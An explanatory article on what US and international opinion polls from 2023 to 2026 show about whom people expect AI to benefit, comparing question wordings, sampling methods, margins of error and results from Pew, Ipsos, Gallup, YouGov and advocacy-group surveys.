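# What opinion polls show about who people expect AI to benefit

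## How polls ask who will benefit from AI

Between 2023 and late 2026, several organisations asked the public whom they expected artificial intelligence (AI) to help: Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in the United States; the polling companies Gallup, Ipsos and YouGov; and the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that commissions polls on AI. Their results can look contradictory. In autumn 2025, about half of American adults told Ipsos that people like them were likely to benefit from AI. A year earlier, only about a quarter had told Pew that AI was more likely to benefit them than to harm them. Interpreting such figures requires knowing what the pollster asked and how it found its respondents. The polls measure expectations, so they cannot show who will in fact benefit.

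### Four kinds of question

A personal-benefit question is about the respondent or people like them. In August 2024, Pew asked Americans whether the increased use of AI was more likely to "harm you than benefit you" or to "benefit you than harm you". McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 43% chose harm, 24% chose benefit and 33% chose "not sure".

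With a group-benefit question, the pollster presents a list of groups and asks about each one. Google commissioned one such survey, Ipsos (2026), for which Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The instruction was "please indicate whether you think that group will benefit from AI or not". Respondents rated each group on a four-step scale from "very likely to benefit" to "not at all likely to benefit", or said they did not know.

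A distribution question is about who gets most of the gains. In a poll for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Ipsos (2026) asked "who will benefit from the widespread use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work?" The answers included only business owners and executives, mostly business owners and executives, both sides equally, mostly workers, and only workers.

Finally, some polls ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks without specifying who benefits. Ipsos has asked people in many countries such a question for some years. *Public Opinion*, a chapter from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), paraphrases it as whether AI products and services "offer more benefits than drawbacks". Agreement rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said such products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

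These four questions measure different opinions, so people can answer some hopefully and others gloomily without contradicting themselves. Suppose a translator expects AI to speed up medical research and make many goods cheaper. She also thinks that company owners will take most of the money, that the average worker will come out slightly ahead, and that her own trade will disappear. She can honestly agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, rate workers as likely to benefit, pick "mostly business owners / executives", and tell Pew that AI will harm her.

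Each answer also leaves out information that the others do not provide. Someone who expects owners to gain most may think workers will gain a little, gain nothing, or lose. If respondents rate workers as likely to benefit, they have not said how much workers will benefit or whether anyone else will benefit more. A majority for "more benefits than drawbacks" is compatible with almost any view about who will benefit.

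### Panels, weights and margins of error

The roughly 1,000 Americans in the Google/Ipsos survey belong to a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom the pollster recruited at random from the population. Ipsos recruits for its KnowledgePanel by drawing a random sample of home addresses, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. Pew recruits for its American Trends Panel in much the same way. It takes a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to them, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every adult could be invited.

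Most people Pew tries to recruit do not end up answering. For the August 2024 survey, McClain and colleagues report that 11% of people responded to the recruitment surveys. Of those Pew then invited to join its panel, 73% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active members when the survey began. Of the members Pew sampled, 91% took part. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

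If the people who drop out differ from the people who stay, the sample is unrepresentative. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. Each of them counts as 1.2 people, and each graduate as 0.8. Ipsos weighted its American sample on the combination of gender and age, and on race and ethnicity, education, region, metropolitan status, language and household income.

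Weighting can correct only the imbalances a pollster measures. Pew weights its polls by how often people use the internet, but Ipsos does not list internet use among its weights for the Google survey. That could matter in a poll about AI, since people who spend more time online may well be more willing to use AI and more likely to like it.

Even a well-weighted random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error expresses how far chance would usually move a result. For a simple random sample it is

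1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 sets the range so that it captures the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, p(1−p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Its square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

Ipsos publishes a margin of error of 3.2 points for its American sample. That figure could come from about 940 people, or from 1,000 with a small allowance for weighting, because uneven weights increase the margin of error. The effect is clearer in Pew's poll of 5,410 people, where the formula without weighting gives 1.3 points but Pew, which accounts for its weights, publishes 1.6.

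In the other 20 countries, Ipsos used opt-in samples rather than random ones. It recruited people from its own and its partners' online panels, and through "river" sampling, which uses links and advertisements to reach people as they browse the web. It set targets for the mix of respondents and then weighted the results by gender, age, region and, where it had the data, education. The margin-of-error formula does not apply to these samples because it depends on each person's chance of selection, which is unknown when people opt in.

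For these countries, Ipsos gives a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.8 points, a range based on a statistical model. Ipsos widens it to 5.3 points to allow for uneven weights, using a design effect of 1.5. (The usual adjustment multiplies the interval by the square root of the design effect, which would give about 4.7. Ipsos does not explain the difference.) Both ranges assume that the weighted volunteers resemble the people who never volunteered, so neither accounts for the possibility that people who join online panels think differently about AI.

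### What Americans told Ipsos and Google

Ipsos asked about eight groups. The American answers, added up from the rounded percentages in the results that Ipsos published, were as follows.

| Group | Very or somewhat likely to benefit | Not very or not at all likely | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 64% | 18% | 16% |
| University students | 62% | 23% | 13% |
| Educators | 60% | 24% | 15% |
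| Society as a whole | 55% | 29% | 14% |
| Workers | 51% | 32% | 15% |
| Primary and secondary students | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| People like me | 49% | 33% | 16% |
| Underrepresented groups | 34% | 38% | 27% |

Taken alone, the figure for workers suggests that a slim majority of Americans expect AI to be good for working people, but most gave a pessimistic answer to a later question in the same survey. Ipsos asked the same respondents to choose between two statements about AI in the workplace. In the United States, 67% chose the statement that AI would "eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, ultimately hurting workers", and 29% chose the statement that it would "create new jobs and new ways of working, ultimately helping workers". About 4% chose neither.

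Some people must have said both that workers were likely to benefit and that workplace AI would ultimately hurt them. In the sample, 51% gave the first answer and 67% gave the second, so at least 18% must have given both (51 + 67 − 100 = 18), though rounding could shift that minimum by a point or two. That is more than a third of those who called workers likely beneficiaries, and the true overlap could be much larger.

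Respondents could have given both answers without being careless. "Somewhat likely to benefit", the answer that 38% gave for workers, is mild enough to fit someone who thinks AI will take the drudgery out of many jobs and also eliminate many others. In the forced choice, respondents had to make an overall judgment about AI in the workplace, and the statements tied workers' fate to the number of jobs. None of the statements fit someone who expects fewer but better jobs. A newspaper could write an accurate headline from either result, but the two headlines would give opposite impressions.

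Ipsos did not ask whether companies, governments or wealthy people would benefit from AI. In the United States, disabled people ranked first among the eight groups it did ask about, based on the share of respondents who thought some benefit was likely. The table therefore doesn't show whether Americans expect disabled people to gain more than the firms that sell AI.

### Why 49% and 24% can both be right

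The "people like me" item is in effect a personal-benefit question inside a group-benefit list, so it seems natural to compare it with Pew's. In that survey 49% of American adults thought people like them were likely to benefit, while only 24% in Pew's expected AI to benefit them. Chance cannot explain the 25-point gap, since the margins of error are 3.2 and 1.6 points, or about 3.6 points on the difference. The kind of sample doesn't obviously explain it either, because both pollsters used American probability panels recruited by address.

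The most obvious difference is the wording. Pew offered harm as an alternative, so people had to weigh it against benefit. Ipsos and Google did not mention harm, so a respondent who expected a small benefit and a larger harm could truthfully answer "somewhat likely to benefit", but would have told Pew "harm". Most of the 49% chose "somewhat likely" (36%) rather than "very likely" (13%). Pew's respondents were also twice as likely to say they were unsure (33% against 16%), perhaps because weighing good against bad is harder than identifying some good. One question also asked about "people like me" and the other about "you". A respondent can think that people of her age and education will benefit from AI without being confident that she will.

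Wording may not account for the whole gap, because the fieldwork was more than a year apart and Americans' experience of AI changed in that time. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) shows chatbot use in the United States doubling from 20% to 40% between 2023 and 2025, and some of the new users may have come to expect more from AI. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different wording in the same week. Without such a test, the comparison is good evidence that the two questions are not interchangeable, but it does little to show that Americans grew more hopeful.

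### Sponsors and their questions

Google, which develops and sells AI, paid for the Ipsos survey. That alone is no reason to doubt the percentages, because Ipsos used an established panel and published the questions alongside the answers. Some of the results were unfavourable to the industry, and 58% of Americans agreed that technology companies were introducing AI irresponsibly. A sponsor has more influence over which questions are asked, and this limits the topics on which a poll can produce findings.

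Ipsos also ran the Groundwork Collaborative survey, using the same American panel as it did for Google. It interviewed 1,533 people between 11 and 16 June 2026, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* calls Groundwork "a liberal group", and the group's interest was in inequality. The main finding in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) is that 51% expected AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, compared with 6% for workers. Google's survey could not have produced that finding because its list of groups did not include owners or executives. Groundwork's question about who would benefit left out students, teachers and disabled people, the groups for which Google's respondents were most hopeful.

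## Whether people expect AI to benefit them personally

When pollsters ask Americans to weigh AI's benefit against its harm in their own lives, more now choose harm than benefit. The two answers were about equally common in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew asked 11,004 adults that month about AI at work, and the most common answer about their own prospects was "not sure".

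### Early answers about AI at work

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a Pew survey. Respondents first read that some employers were using AI to hire workers, to evaluate them "or even to do jobs humans used to do". Pew then asked them to look two decades ahead and say what "the outcome will be" of using AI at work for workers generally, for "you, personally" and for the U.S. economy.

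| | AI will help more than it hurts | Equally help and hurt | AI will hurt more than it helps | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers generally | 13% | 32% | 32% | 22% |
| You, personally | 16% | 30% | 15% | 38% |
| The U.S. economy | 19% | 34% | 20% | 27% |

Twice as many people expected AI to hurt workers in general as expected it to hurt them personally. Nearly all of this difference reflects uncertainty rather than optimism about themselves. The share answering "not sure" was 16 points higher for the personal question, while the share expecting AI to help was only 3 points higher.

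The answer options may have contributed to that. Pew's question about help and hurt had no option for people who expected no effect, so retired people who expected none may have chosen "not sure" as the closest fit. About four in ten respondents had no paid job, and roughly half of those were retired. In a separate question, 19% said workplace AI would have no impact on them, while only 2% said it would have no impact on workers generally.

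Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. The question is about a feeling and doesn't specify whose daily life is at stake, so someone with a secure job could be concerned for other people.

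### The public and the experts

In Pew's August 2024 survey, 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them and 43% expected harm. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between 14 August and 31 October 2024. McClain and colleagues report that 76% of these experts expected AI to benefit them, 15% expected harm and 9% were unsure.

There is no register of AI experts to sample at random, so Pew listed people who had written or presented work for any of 21 conferences on AI in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered topics from technical research and business to policy, social science and ethics. Pew's researchers used public information and an email-finding service to contact those on the list who lived in the United States. Participants had to confirm where they lived and that their work or research related to AI.

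Pew had no reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so it left the experts' answers unweighted and says that they represent only the experts who responded. A margin of error would mean little for such a sample. The method also favours people who publish or speak in public over engineers who build AI systems but do neither. Still, the 52-point gap between the experts and the public is too large to attribute solely to which experts responded.

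The gap extends well beyond the personal question.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the U.S. over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the U.S. over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
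| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The experts were also far more positive than the public about AI's effect on the economy. But about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

More men than women expected AI to benefit them personally, both among the experts (81% to 64%) and among the public (31% to 18%). The gap between male and female experts was wider on AI's effect on the country, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive impact.

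### Why the experts expect more for themselves

The experts may be more hopeful because they understand AI better or because they have more to gain from it. Their pay and education may also explain the difference, since well-paid, highly educated people could be more hopeful whether or not they work on AI. Pew did not design the study to separate these explanations, but some of its figures help distinguish them.

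The experts' knowledge, or at least their different beliefs about what AI can do, probably explains some of the answers about jobs. When Pew asked whether AI would drive people around better than professional drivers, 51% of the experts said yes, compared with 19% of the public. Anyone who believes that will expect fewer truck drivers. It's harder to show that knowledge makes people hopeful about their own lives. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 50%. Hearing a lot about AI is not the same as doing research on it, so this evidence counts only against the simple idea that familiarity makes people optimistic.

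Self-interest is an especially plausible explanation for the experts' answers about personal benefit. Demand for AI researchers rises as AI spreads, so an expert who told Pew that AI would benefit her may have been accurately describing her own career prospects. A nurse or a translator could then infer very little about their own prospects from her answer. But career benefits alone cannot explain why the experts were also 39 points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country. Their stake in AI would have to influence their judgement of its wider effects. Pew did find that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, or people who distrust companies may stay in universities.

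It is easier to test whether the make-up of the two groups explains the gap, at least for sex. Given the figures for men, women and all experts, about seven in ten of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, about 73% of the experts would have expected to benefit instead of 76%, so sex accounts for very little of the gap.

Income may account for more of the gap between experts and the public. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, a later survey discussed below, breaks down answers to a similar question about personal benefit by family income. Excluding people who were unsure or expected equal good and bad, 59% of upper-income adults were positive, compared with 43% of all adults. The same calculation for the 2024 question gives 84% of experts and 36% of the public. The difference is 16 points between upper-income adults and all adults, and 48 points between experts and the public.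 If the two surveys are comparable enough, income might explain about a third of the gap between experts and the public. This is a rough estimate, because the questions differed and many of the experts probably have more education than most upper-income Americans.

The remaining difference between experts and other people could come from knowledge, self-interest or the traits that lead people to work on AI. Conference authors have all three. To separate these explanations, a pollster would need to compare the experts with people who have similar degrees and incomes but no career in AI, and with people who understand AI well and stand to lose from it.

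### What Gallup asks about society

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The question is about society in general, so it doesn't measure what people expect for themselves. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% saw more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In 2026, 9% saw more good than harm and 52% saw equal amounts.

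Americans therefore seemed to warm to AI and then cool again. But answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement hardly changed over the same years, with 52% more concerned than excited in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Since more than half of Gallup's respondents choose the middle answer, a modest change of mood may move many people between "equal" and "more harm".

The two pollsters agree much more closely about young adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that the share who saw more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of the same age group who were more concerned than excited was 42%, 39%, 47% and 55% in those four years. Both pollsters found a small dip followed by a steep rise, even though they asked different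 questions, so either result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gallup and Pew also found growing pessimism about jobs. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. Neither question was about the respondent's own job.

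Some of Pew's other questions are also about people in general. For its September 2025 report, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how AI would affect various human abilities. Half thought AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% thought AI would improve it. On problem-solving, 38% expected people to get worse and 29% expected them to get better. A respondent could expect AI to harm other people's relationships and still be confident that it wouldn't affect her own.

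### Polls of 2026 on people's own lives

In April 2025, a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 38% expected more good than harm and 18% gave no opinion. The share expecting more harm had risen to 55% in the Quinnipiac poll released on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

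Pew's figures from the month before look milder. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February for *Americans and AI 2026*, asking what AI's impact would be "on you, personally over the next 20 years". They found that 23% expected a very or somewhat positive impact, 31% a very or somewhat negative one, and 27% an equally positive and negative one, while 19% were not sure.

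Pew changed its question between August 2024 and 2026, so the fall in the share of Americans expecting personal harm, from 43% to 31%, may not reflect a change in opinion. In 2024 people could choose only harm, benefit or "not sure", whereas in 2026 more than a quarter chose a new middle option. The share giving a positive answer barely differed (24% and 23%), so the middle option probably attracted people who would otherwise have chosen harm or "not sure". Quinnipiac's results are better evidence of a trend because it asked about harm and good in day-to-day life in both of its polls, and they suggest that pessimism has grown.

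Many people who expect little from AI in the long run find it useful now. About half of American adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used chatbots. Among these users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it, while 58% said chatbots made them better informed and 10% said less informed. Users were less positive about the effect on their creativity, which 43% said chatbots helped and 22% said they hurt. Slightly more users said chatbots hurt their relationships with other people (15%) than said they helped (13%).

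Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still fear that similar software will take her job within 20 years, or worry about her privacy. When Pew asked what AI would do to the security of "your personal information", 71% of all adults said it would become less secure and 3% said more secure.

### Whether people expect better for themselves than for others

In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues also asked about AI's impact on society, with the same answer choices. People were gloomier about AI's impact on society than about its impact on themselves. The table gives both sets of answers and the share of each group who use chatbots.

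| Group | Positive for them | Negative for them | Positive for society | Negative for society | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 23% | 31% | 16% | 40% | 49% |
| Ages 18–29 | 20% | 37% | 14% | 48% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 26% | 30% | 17% | 39% | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 24% | 28% | 18% | 38% | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% | 28% | 15% | 35% | 23% |
| Lower income | 17% | 32% | 14% | 40% | 41% |
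| Middle income | 22% | 32% | 16% | 42% | 49% |
| Upper income | 34% | 24% | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| Men | 29% | 27% | 22% | 36% | 50% |
| Women | 17% | 33% | 11% | 43% | 47% |

Every group in the table was less negative about its own future than about society's. More upper-income Americans expected AI to have a positive than a negative impact on themselves, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones when they were asked about society.

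Pew asked about society first, which may have encouraged people to treat their own case as different, but question order is probably not the whole explanation. When Pew randomized the order in December 2022, people were still much less likely to expect harm for themselves than for workers generally.

Ipsos got the opposite ranking in a survey for Google, where 55% of Americans thought society as a whole was likely to benefit and 49% thought people like them were. Both results make sense if people expect AI to affect their own lives less than it affects the country, for better and for worse. Ipsos asked only about benefit, and people can more easily find some benefit in a society of more than 300 million than in their own lives. Many of Pew's respondents, meanwhile, seem to expect the worst of the harm to fall on others. Pew's 2022 survey supports this reading, since 62% expected workplace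 AI to have a major impact on workers generally and only 28% on themselves.

People can hold these beliefs without wishful thinking. If a tenth of workers lost their livelihoods to AI and the rest were unaffected, most people would be right to expect little harm to themselves but considerable harm to workers as a whole.

### Age, income and use of AI

Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect a negative impact on their own lives, at 37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups. The difference is larger than chance would explain, given the 4.3-point margin of error for under-30s. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over expected a positive impact, so they were not much more hopeful than under-30s, but 29% of them were unsure.

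Only upper-income adults (above about $155,600 a year for a household of three) leaned towards expecting a positive impact. Lower-income and middle-income adults were equally likely to expect a negative impact (32%), but the lower-income group was more often unsure (27% against 16%). Quinnipiac also reported a stark divide by household income in April 2025. Income may stand in for education, type of job or savings invested in shares, and a table that splits people by income alone doesn't show which of these matters.

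Chatbot use is a poor guide to which groups expect to benefit from AI. Two-thirds of under-30s use chatbots, as do two-thirds of upper-income adults. But under-30s are 17 points more likely to expect AI to affect their own futures negatively than positively, while upper-income adults lean positive by 10 points. Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate, yet men were far more likely than women to expect AI to affect them positively. These are group averages, so users within each group may still be more hopeful than non-users.

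Pew's question about how much people had heard or read about AI comes closer to comparing individuals. Among those who had heard or read a lot, 29% expected AI to be good for them, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting a negative impact was 31% in both groups. Those who had heard more were also less often unsure.

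## Whether people expect companies, the wealthy or governments to gain most

People who expect AI to be bad for the country may still expect someone to benefit from it. In the Groundwork survey, about half of American workers named business owners and executives. Pollsters rarely ask directly who will benefit. More often they ask whether everyone will gain, whether people trust AI companies, or what the government should do about the profits. Readers can easily mistake the answers for forecasts of who will gain most.

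### Business owners or workers

In June 2026, Ipsos surveyed adults aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one, on behalf of Groundwork Collaborative. It asked them who, "in general", would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) gives the full answers.

| Who will benefit from AI at work | Share |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
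| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners and executives, and workers, equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |
| Skipped the question | 3% |

The margin of error is 2.7 points, so the combined 51% for owners and executives may not be a true majority of the workforce. The gap between that 51% and the 6% for workers is too large to be due to chance.

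Most respondents (68%) expected workers to get some of the benefit, though often the smaller share. This figure includes people who answered "mostly" owners and executives, since that answer leaves some benefit for workers, along with those who answered "equally", "mostly workers" or "only workers". Another 30% ruled out any benefit for workers, by choosing owners and executives alone or nobody.

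Yet 67% of the same sample said that AI would make "the worker experience worse" by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, while 30% chose the alternative, that AI would free up time and help workers with harder tasks. At least 35% of respondents (68 + 67 − 100) must have expected workers both to get some of the benefit and to have a worse time at work.

The result suits Groundwork's liberal politics. Its spokesman Alex Jacquez told Semafor that Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of a public stake in AI firms could be "part of a solution." That idea is easier to argue for if owners will take most of the gains. Groundwork's politics probably did not bias the sample, because Ipsos weighted it by party and 2024 presidential vote. The answer options were also balanced between owners and workers.

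The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the publicity. Groundwork Collaborative put the 51% at the top of its list of findings, while Ipsos left it out of its summary of the survey. In *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, Groundwork's vice-president Elizabeth Pancotti said that workers "across the board" report AI putting more pressure on productivity. But Ipsos had asked what AI "will" do in American workplaces, so the 67% were making a prediction rather than reporting their experience.

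Employed respondents were less pessimistic about their own jobs. Among them, 34% expected AI to improve their job, 34% expected no effect, 24% thought it would make their job worse and 6% thought it would replace them. Groundwork Collaborative reports that 46% of college graduates expected an improvement, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. It did not publish results by education for the question about who benefits.

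The category "business owners and executives" includes café owners as well as the heads of AI companies. None of the American polls discussed here asked about wealthy people as a group. In a King's College London poll, 65% of the British public said AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

### Gains that benefit everyone

Between 9 and 11 May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult US citizens how likely it was that "AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone". 8% said very likely, 28% somewhat likely, 24% slightly unlikely and 39% very unlikely. YouGov gives the total for "unlikely" as 64%, one point more than the sum of the rounded figures.

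Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought gains for everyone were unlikely, but 48% of Democrats answered "very unlikely", compared with 40% of independents and 31% of Republicans. Adults under 30 were more hopeful, with 45% saying such gains were at least somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

Six in ten of the same young adults were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, compared with about half of all adults. Pew also found that people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on their own lives. Young people may think AI will make the country richer in ways that benefit most people, but still fear that they will be looking for their first good job when jobs are hardest to find.

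Because the question asked about gains for "everyone", a respondent who expected nine people in ten to gain could truthfully answer "very unlikely". So could one who expected no economic gains at all. Neither would be predicting that companies or the rich would do best. The scale was also unbalanced. "Slightly unlikely" is milder than "somewhat likely", so it may have attracted people with no strong view, especially as YouGov reports no "not sure" answers. Setting aside the 24% who chose it leaves 39% who thought gains for everyone very unlikely and 36% who thought them at least somewhat likely, a much closer result than 64% to 36%. It would be safer to quote the two ends of the scale, where nearly five times as many people chose "very unlikely" as "very likely".

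The other three questions about AI in that poll covered its pace, the threat to family jobs and its long-term impact on society. YouGov did not ask which groups would gain.

Among people who thought AI was likely to bring gains for everyone, 55% were optimistic about its long-term impact on society. Among those who thought such gains unlikely, 69% were pessimistic. YouGov suggests that doubts about shared gains help explain the pessimism. Pessimism could also cause the doubts, since people who dislike AI for other reasons may be reluctant to agree with anything good about it.

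### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute mostly asks voters how the government should regulate AI, but in at least one survey it also asked who would gain. On 15 January 2024 it asked 1,022 American voters online whether "advances in the technology will be good or bad for the following groups". *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a presentation by the communications firm Seven Letter, gives the results.

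| Group | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Big companies | 66% | 34% |
| Me personally | 54% | 46% |
| People like me | 54% | 46% |
| Young people | 53% | 47% |
| Society generally | 48% | 52% |
| Middle class people | 46% | 54% |
| Working class people | 44% | 56% |
| Old people | 39% | 61% |

Big companies, which were not on Google's list, came first here, 22 points ahead of working-class people. But like Google's, this ranking does not show who people thought would gain most.

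The order of the groups is more informative than the percentages. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the figures leave out people who were unsure, and many people are unsure about this subject. The 54% who thought AI would be good for them personally is also far above the 36% Pew found seven months later, after excluding unsure respondents.

The AI Policy Institute's better-known results are about trust and regulation. In July 2023 YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for the institute, and 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The institute's *AIPI Survey* reports that in a later survey 73% agreed and 14% disagreed that "tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". This second result probably overstates distrust a little, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.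 Gallup and Bentley University also found distrust in 2026, when only 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, as Semafor reports.

Whether people trust companies does not show who they expect to gain from AI. A patient may not trust drug companies to judge the safety of their own medicines, and still think that patients gain more from those medicines than shareholders do. An investor may trust AI executives completely and expect them to get very rich. People can also think companies have selfish motives without expecting them to succeed. According to CBS News, large majorities of Americans think AI companies encourage people to use AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Respondents could believe that and still expect competition, lawsuits or regulation to stop the companies from achieving those aims.

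In 2026 the AI Policy Institute concentrated on elections. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports surveys of 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts in January and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. In both, 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. Such figures are useful to a group that wants candidates to support regulation. The institute says it aims to educate policymakers and the public about the need for oversight of "catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence", and its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for legislation.

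The AI Policy Institute's samples are opt-in. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it recruited 1,007 likely voters from online panels through the supplier Cint Exchange. It weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The published margin of error is 4.2 points, about the same as for a random sample of 540 people. As with any opt-in sample, that margin covers only part of the uncertainty.

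### Workers or technology companies

Blue Rose Research tests which political messages raise support for Democrats. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* describes its survey of 6,594 people from online panels on 11 March 2026. Blue Rose asked them whether the government's more important priority in managing the growth of AI should be helping displaced workers or supporting technology companies.

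The first option was to help American workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if that meant "limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit from AI". The second was to give technology companies incentives to keep innovating so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, even if that "allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents preferred the first option by 58% to 20%, with 22% not sure. It led among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (67% to 15%), swing voters (56% to 23%) and Trump voters (50% to 24%).

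The wording is arguably loaded, because choosing workers meant smaller profits for technology companies, whereas choosing companies meant lost jobs for Americans. Each option also bundled several policies together. Neither suited people who wanted AI companies to keep innovating and taxpayers to support anyone who lost a job, or people who doubted that AI would eliminate many jobs.

Support for an option in a poll can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In a June 2026 experiment by the AI Policy Institute, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections. Blue Rose's 58% likewise reflects a preference for its first option over one particular alternative. A gentler description of support for technology companies might well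 have drawn more than 20%.

Even so, the result shows that many people, including many Trump voters, put displaced workers ahead of company profits and competition with other countries when they believe they must choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar result from a less loaded poll, which asked people to rate the importance of several government aims. About eight in ten called protecting the workforce extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim highly, so they did not have to choose between workers and an unattractive alternative.

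The choice Blue Rose offered between workers and companies, which Gizmodo covered under a headline about AI as a "wealth inequality machine", was about what the government should do. Blue Rose came closer to measuring expectations the day before, when it asked 2,716 people whether they trusted the statement by leaders in government and the technology industry that AI will "create economic productivity that benefits everyone". Of those asked, 36% trusted it and 56% distrusted it. Similarly, 36% of the Economist/YouGov respondents in May called gains for everyone likely.

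Part of that distrust was surely aimed at the leaders rather than the claim. When Blue Rose asked about the same leaders saying that AI would not cause widespread job losses, 67% distrusted them. The 11-point difference suggests that people were also judging what the leaders said.

Some of the suspicion may have little to do with AI. In December 2025, 64% of Blue Rose's respondents said that things in America were "rigged for the elite", and 26% said they were mostly fair. Anyone who thinks things are rigged would probably expect owners and executives to gain most from any new technology. To find out how much of the suspicion is specific to AI, a pollster would have to also ask the Groundwork question about something else, such as robots or cheaper energy.

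### What people want done with the gains

Just Capital, an American non-profit that polls people about how companies should behave, has asked Americans who should benefit from AI. Its *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Agreement was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents, and it reached 78% to 80% among people aged 25 to 44. The summary doesn't give the sample size or the exact wording, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

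Some people who think everyone should share in AI's wealth may be confident that everyone will, while others may want a new law because they expect the companies to keep the wealth. The 65% is therefore compatible with the Economist/YouGov result that 64% thought gains for everyone unlikely. The two percentages come from different samples, so they don't show how many people hold both views.

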